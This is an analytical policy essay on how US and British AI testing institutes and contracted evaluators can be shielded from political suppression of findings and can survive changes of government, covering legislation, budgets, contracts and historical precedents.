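A government can put pressure on the outside evaluators it pays. US federal agencies can normally end a contract at any time if they pay for the work already done, so an evaluator that gets half its income from CAISI would hesitate to publish a result the White House disliked. Staff with security clearances may also have to submit their writing for official review, which would leave them hardly freer than civil servants. Scale AI had more independence with DualChem because it put its own money into the work and published under its own name, though none of its results embarrassed the government.

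Developers restrict evaluators in less obvious ways. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely control who runs a test, what it covers, how people interpret it and what the public sees. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication.

Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to place evaluators inside their companies has brought this dispute into the open. Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publishing findings already threaten those evaluators' independence. Readers can see the conclusions of METR's October study but can't check them, because Anthropic redacted parts of it. Some restriction is reasonable, since people with an employee's access see trade secrets and unreleased plans, and no company would let them publish whatever they wanted. The problem is that Anthropic decides for itself which passages are trade secrets.

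Using both in-house and outside testers should help, because they face pressure from different parties. Suppose a ministry would suppress one in five of its institute's unwelcome findings, and a developer would suppress half of its evaluator's. If both testers find the same problem and the two decisions are independent, the public misses it one time in ten. But the decisions will sometimes be linked. When the White House and an American developer both want a new model to succeed, they may want to suppress the same finding.

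Findings are harder for a government to suppress when it shares them with a foreign partner. The US and British governments both put their names to the report on Kimi K3, so Washington could not have suppressed the results without London's agreement. This protection would probably be weaker for an American model, because Britain's AISI needs American developers for access and the White House already wants to review their models first.

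### Protections

Political control of official numbers is an old problem, and governments have tried several solutions that they could apply to AI testing.

A fixed term in office is the weakest of these protections in the United States. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but President Trump dismissed her partway through it on 1 August 2025, hours after the bureau reported weak job figures. The figures had still come out on time, protected by a publication calendar that the bureau sets in advance.

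A law could give AI testers a similar duty, requiring them to publish a summary within 30 days of a model's release, with dangerous details in a classified annex and a statement of what kind of material they left out. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after finishing it, so the deadline is realistic. The duty has to be firm, because a clause like "as appropriate" would let the officials it was meant to bind decide what to publish. The duty also would not cover tests that officials decide not to run.

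Arm's-length status goes further. Until 2010 Britain's Treasury wrote its own economic forecasts, and people suspected chancellors of making them too optimistic. The Office for Budget Responsibility now writes them. The law gives it complete discretion over its work, and the government needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. Giving AISI the same status would let its director speak to Parliament without speaking for a minister. AISI might become less useful to ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, because part of its value to them comes from sitting in the same meetings. But the Office still gets confidential government tax data, which suggests that the loss would be small.

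A simpler way to protect findings from political influence is to report them to the legislature. American inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, report to Congress twice a year. The head of the department can add comments but can't rewrite the report. This arrangement protects the reports better than it protects the inspectors general, about 17 of whom President Trump dismissed in one night in January 2025.

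In June a House committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer argues that this would help insulate the centre from political influence. It would make CAISI harder to abolish, but officials could still tell the centre to withhold its findings unless the bill also required it to publish them.

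Outside evaluators need the same protection in their contracts. An evaluator could have the right to publish 30 days after submitting its report, while the customer or developer could ask a neutral arbitrator to remove trade secrets and dangerous instructions. A government could agree to end the contract early only for poor work. These clauses cost almost nothing, and a customer's refusal to accept them would warn the evaluator that the customer may try to interfere with the findings.

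Both governments could show how often politics affects findings by keeping a register of every evaluation that records when testers finished it and either when it was published or why it was withheld. An auditor outside the ministry, such as GAO or Britain's National Audit Office, would sort the findings into alarming and reassuring ones and publish the totals. If AISI had finished 20 of each and published ten of each, ministers would have a good answer to their critics. If it had published 15 reassuring findings and two alarming ones, the auditor would have to read the 18 unpublished alarming ones and decide whether security concerns explained the difference.

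## Whether testing capacity survives a change of government

An incoming government can hold back a report, close the team that wrote it, or cancel an outside evaluator's contract. Britain changed its governing party in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, when neither institute was more than 15 months old. Both institutes are still testing models, although the American one has no permanent director.

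### Seven names in three and a half years

| Date | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI in October. The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute in November | The Conservative government sets up the Foundation Model Taskforce in April, renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turns it into the AI Safety Institute in November |
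| July 2024 | No change | Labour wins the general election |
| January–February 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, leaves | Labour renames the institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI | The Spending Review gives AISI £240 million |
| April–July 2026 | Collin Burns lasts four days as director. Chris Fall takes over and resigns within months | No change |
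| October 2026 | The centre now goes by CAISSI | The Treasury adds £120 million |

Revoking Biden's AI executive order did less damage to the US AI Safety Institute than its supporters feared. *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* (Baksh, 2025) describes worries in Congress about whether the institute would survive. Because the Commerce Department had put the institute inside NIST, an agency that Congress founded in 1901, the revocation removed the institute's instructions but left its staff, offices and budget in place.

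The institute's instructions changed a good deal under Trump. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, a conversation published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kelly said the mission was to advance "the science of AI safety", which meant assessing and reducing the risks of advanced models. The centre now also has to compare American models with foreign ones and resist foreign regulation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the 2025 change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The testing never stopped, but the mission changed more than MacKenzie suggested.

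The agreements with developers survived the change of government much better than the directors did. The Trump administration kept the two that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed under Biden and added three more. Axios reported that it renegotiated the terms of the original two to fit its own AI plan. The partnership with Scale AI also survived, although the government partner was renamed twice.

Burns had worked at Anthropic before spending four days at CAISI. Since Fall's resignation, the head of NIST has also served as acting director, according to ABC News. The centre still published its assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the two months after Fall left, so a testing team can apparently work for a while without a leader, but it will have more trouble getting funding or filling vacancies.

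The administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier. The move might give the centre more influence until January 2029, but it could hurt the centre after that, because most White House staff leave with the president, whereas career officials at NIST stay.

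In Britain the new government kept the institute but dropped some of its subjects. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the February 2025 renaming in a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of the department would handle. He also gave it new work, including a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, and told it to test models from any country, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Ian Hogarth, whom the Conservatives appointed to lead the taskforce in 2023, still chairs the institute.

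Both governments therefore kept the tests for hacking and weapons and dropped or rewrote the parts that their voters argue about. New names may have helped the institutes survive, since they let incoming ministers keep their predecessors' institute and call it their own. Testing for biological weapons risks is fairly secure inside a government of either party. Work on bias is more likely to be cut, so a country that wants it to continue through every election would do better to fund universities and nonprofits to do it.

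### A statute without money

Supporters of CAISI want Congress to write it into law so that no president can close it alone. But a statute may offer limited protection, as the history of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows. Congress created OTA by statute in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. Its board had six members of Congress from each party, and it produced about 750 studies, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

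In November 1994 Republicans won both houses, having promised to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of that spending. Some Republicans also resented its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan. The House voted to save a smaller version, but the final spending bill provided only enough money to wind the office up, and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA. In 2019 House Democrats proposed $6 million to reopen it, but the final spending bill left the money out.

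The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a founding law and a board split evenly between the parties, but it served only Congress, which was looking for something to cut. A statute gives some protection against a president, who can't repeal it, but that protection is limited. Congress recognised the US Agency for International Development in law in 1998, yet the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes and shut down its operations in 2025.

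### The bill to put CAISI into law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, a fourth name for the same body. The drafters seem to have lost track themselves, because one line of the June text uses CAISI's existing name instead. The main terms in that text, which the committee later amended, are:

- The Commerce Secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term.
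- The centre tests American models under voluntary agreements and has no power to regulate.
- It may publish its evaluations but doesn't have to, and it needs a developer's consent to publish information the developer supplied.
- The Secretary may hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary, roughly $290,000.
- Congress may provide up to $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032.
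- The whole section expires five years after it becomes law.

The bill would ease CAISI's pay problem, since $290,000 is about the least that METR offers people who run evaluations. But a Commerce Secretary who disliked the centre could appoint a weak director and hire nobody. If the president signed the bill in spring 2027, it would remain in force through the change of president in January 2029 and expire in 2032, before the next possible change in January 2033.

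The bill would also authorise the $20 million without providing it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, as it now does for CAISI without an authorising law. For 2026 it appropriated "up to" $10 million, according to Roll Call. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called $20 million a year insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts. CAISI would have about a sixth of AISI's probable yearly budget at $20 million, and close to the same budget at $100 million.

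The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June and added work on standards for AI agents and on how far AI can do AI research by itself. The bill seems not to have advanced since then. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* page on PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists it as still in committee, with no vote by the full House. Five Republicans and two Democrats have joined Obernolte as co-sponsors.

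The bill will die on 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, unless both houses pass it before then, either on its own or as part of another bill, such as the annual defence bill. Democrats won both houses in November and can reintroduce it. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, has said that Democrats will focus on "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

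Other proposals would put CAISI into law as part of a larger deal, which makes them harder to pass. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would also suspend many state AI laws. Trahan has since moved towards tougher rules. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) promises an updated FRONTIER Act that would let the government order a company to pause a model if the company fails to deal with a catastrophic risk. Trump, who dismisses calls for mandatory AI rules, is unlikely to sign that. The narrow bill has a better chance because it gives the centre no power over anyone, but funding matters more to CAISI's survival than either bill. Democrats could put more money for CAISI into the ordinary spending bills, which Trump has to sign to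 keep the rest of the government open.

### Budgets, staff and friends

AISI has no founding statute, so it relies on its funding for protection. Its parent department, DSIT, is much younger than NIST. The Conservatives created DSIT in February 2023, and a prime minister can merge or split departments without a new law. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that AISI would get £240 million, which matches DSIT's plan to 2029–30. Before Labour took office, AISI expected far less. Araujo and colleagues listed its funding in 2024 as £100 million until 2030. If the Treasury's extra £120 million falls within the same period, AISI will have had more than £420 million from 2025–26 onwards.

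Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, so this settlement runs about seven months into the next Parliament, and a new government could reopen it. In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that nobody had budgeted for them. It revived the supercomputer the following year. AISI survived the same review, probably because it already had staff and stopping it would have saved little. An institute funded through a department's agreed budget is safer than one that relies on a minister's promise. CAISI has neither, because Congress decides on its $10 million one year at a time.

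Civil service rules protect staff better than institutions. British civil servants stay when the government changes, and departments must by law recruit them on merit. A minister could still close AISI, but most of its staff would have a claim to redundancy pay or another post, which makes closing it slower and more expensive. American career staff also have protections, but few apply during the trial period, and a young institute has many employees in theirs. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of federal employees who were still in their trial periods. Because CAISI's appointments are also temporary, most of its testers could leave within one presidential term even without dismissals.

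Cross-party support for CAISI is stronger than the fights over AI policy suggest. MeriTalk reports that the proposal to write the centre into law follows a recommendation by a bipartisan House task force in the previous Congress. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A company's support for its own tester deserves some suspicion, and OpenAI may simply prefer one voluntary federal office to fifty state regulators, but its support means that abolishing CAISI would please very few people in Washington. Most of the centre's supporters have not had to commit money to it, though. All 29 members who voted on the bill in June supported the centre, but the committee postponed deciding how much to spend on it.

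Unlike CAISI, AISI has not yet faced a government that set out to undo its predecessor's AI policy. Labour and the Conservatives broadly agreed about AISI. Its increased funding after the 2024 change of government is therefore weaker evidence of durability than the fact that CAISI survived at all, even though AISI is in a much stronger position.

A testing team is also harder to close when other parts of the state need it. Kyle's letter named the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among AISI's partners, and a minister who wanted to close AISI would have to explain to them who would do its work. CAISI has a similar network through TRAINS, but American agencies are large enough to replace CAISI. The NSA already leads on assessing models' hacking ability. If it took over the rest of CAISI's security work, the government could still test models after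 2029, but almost entirely in secret. Developers and outside researchers would lose the part of the system that publishes guidance and works with them.

### Cancelled contracts

Outside evaluators don't have to leave when the government changes, which is one of the better arguments for paying them, but their contracts can be cancelled. Nearly every American federal contract allows "termination for convenience", meaning that the agency can end the contract because it no longer wants the work, even if the contractor has done everything right. The contractor gets its costs so far, the expense of winding up, and usually a reasonable profit on the finished part, but no profit on the work it would have done. Courts rarely intervene unless the agency acted in bad faith.

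Suppose CAISI hires a nonprofit for $1 million to test models for a year, and a new administration ends the contract after the nonprofit has spent $300,000. The nonprofit recovers the $300,000 and perhaps the cost of breaking a lease, but it loses the other $700,000, which six employees' salaries depended on. A large defence company could move such employees to another project, but a nonprofit with 30 staff may have to let them go. The government then loses the testers almost as surely as if it had employed them itself and closed their office.

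Grants are no longer the safer option. US federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, and in 2025 science agencies ended thousands on such grounds. That August, President Trump ordered agencies to write termination for convenience into their grants as well. Most grants from Britain's AISI expire on their own because they pay for one project of limited length. A new British government that lost interest could let them run out and not hold another round.

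Work can also end without anyone deciding to end it. Since 1999 MITRE, a nonprofit that works mainly for the US government, has run the standard public list of known software flaws, which security teams use worldwide. In April 2025 its contract came within a day of lapsing before the cybersecurity agency CISA extended it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, calls this a "contracting fiasco" and reports a plan to write the agency's role into law. A contractor had kept the list going under five presidents, yet the list's supporters still wanted a basis in law for it, as CAISI's supporters do for CAISI.

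### Contractors who outlasted a policy

The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, under a government contract from 1943 to 2006. In 1992 Congress halted nuclear test explosions, which had been the laboratory's main way of finding out whether a design worked, and President Clinton extended the halt the following year. The university kept its contract, and the laboratory's scientists turned to computer simulation and smaller experiments to check that old warheads would still work. When a consortium that included the university took over in 2006, most of the staff kept their jobs under the new employer.

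Los Alamos is the most hopeful precedent for contracted testing. When the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests, the contractor running the lab lost its main method, but the government kept the staff because the warheads still existed and hardly anyone else understood them. Los Alamos also had thousands of employees and determined support from New Mexico's senators. METR has a few dozen people, and a government could probably find someone else to do most of its work, though less well.

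Nonprofits with several funders can continue work that a government stops funding. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. A Harvard laboratory under Douglas Melton went on creating new lines with money from the university, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and a diabetes charity. It had to do this work without equipment bought with federal grants. When President Obama lifted the limit in 2009, the laboratory had the staff, methods and cells ready. No government agency could have kept this work going during those eight years.

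Private funders can also withdraw or collapse, but their failures are not tied to elections. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, promised to return a $1.25 million grant from the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX after the exchange collapsed in 2022. The centre had other donors and carried on. If an evaluator has four equal funders, and each independently has a one in five chance of leaving in any year, it will lose at least one in 59% of years but all four only about once in 600 years. The real risk of losing all four is higher, because AI safety donors know each other and several evaluators rely on the same few.

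So far METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have all kept testing through the changes of government in both countries. None of them depended on a government contract, so their survival is weak evidence about evaluators that do. An evaluator that got 80% of its income from CAISI would probably be more fragile than CAISI itself, which has some protection as part of NIST.

A law that makes developers buy tests is harder to undo than a contract or a budget. A hostile Congress can defund a testing office by leaving a line out of a spending bill, but it has to pass a new law to end compulsory audits. The federal government can, however, override the state laws in Illinois and California. Trahan recounts that the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended many state AI laws for three years,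 so Illinois's audits could still lapse before most developers had completed more than one or two.

What happens to the tests depends on who owns them. AISI published Inspect two months before the 2024 election, and evaluators around the world could go on using it if AISI closed tomorrow. The EU owns its contractors' work, so a future Commission that lost interest could leave the contractors unable to use what they had made. A government that pays for tests could, at almost no cost, let the evaluator keep running the unclassified ones if the contract ends early. When OTA closed, Princeton University put its reports online, where people can still read them all. Nobody could do that for a set of secret questions about nerve agents, which would go unused unless an official retrieved it.
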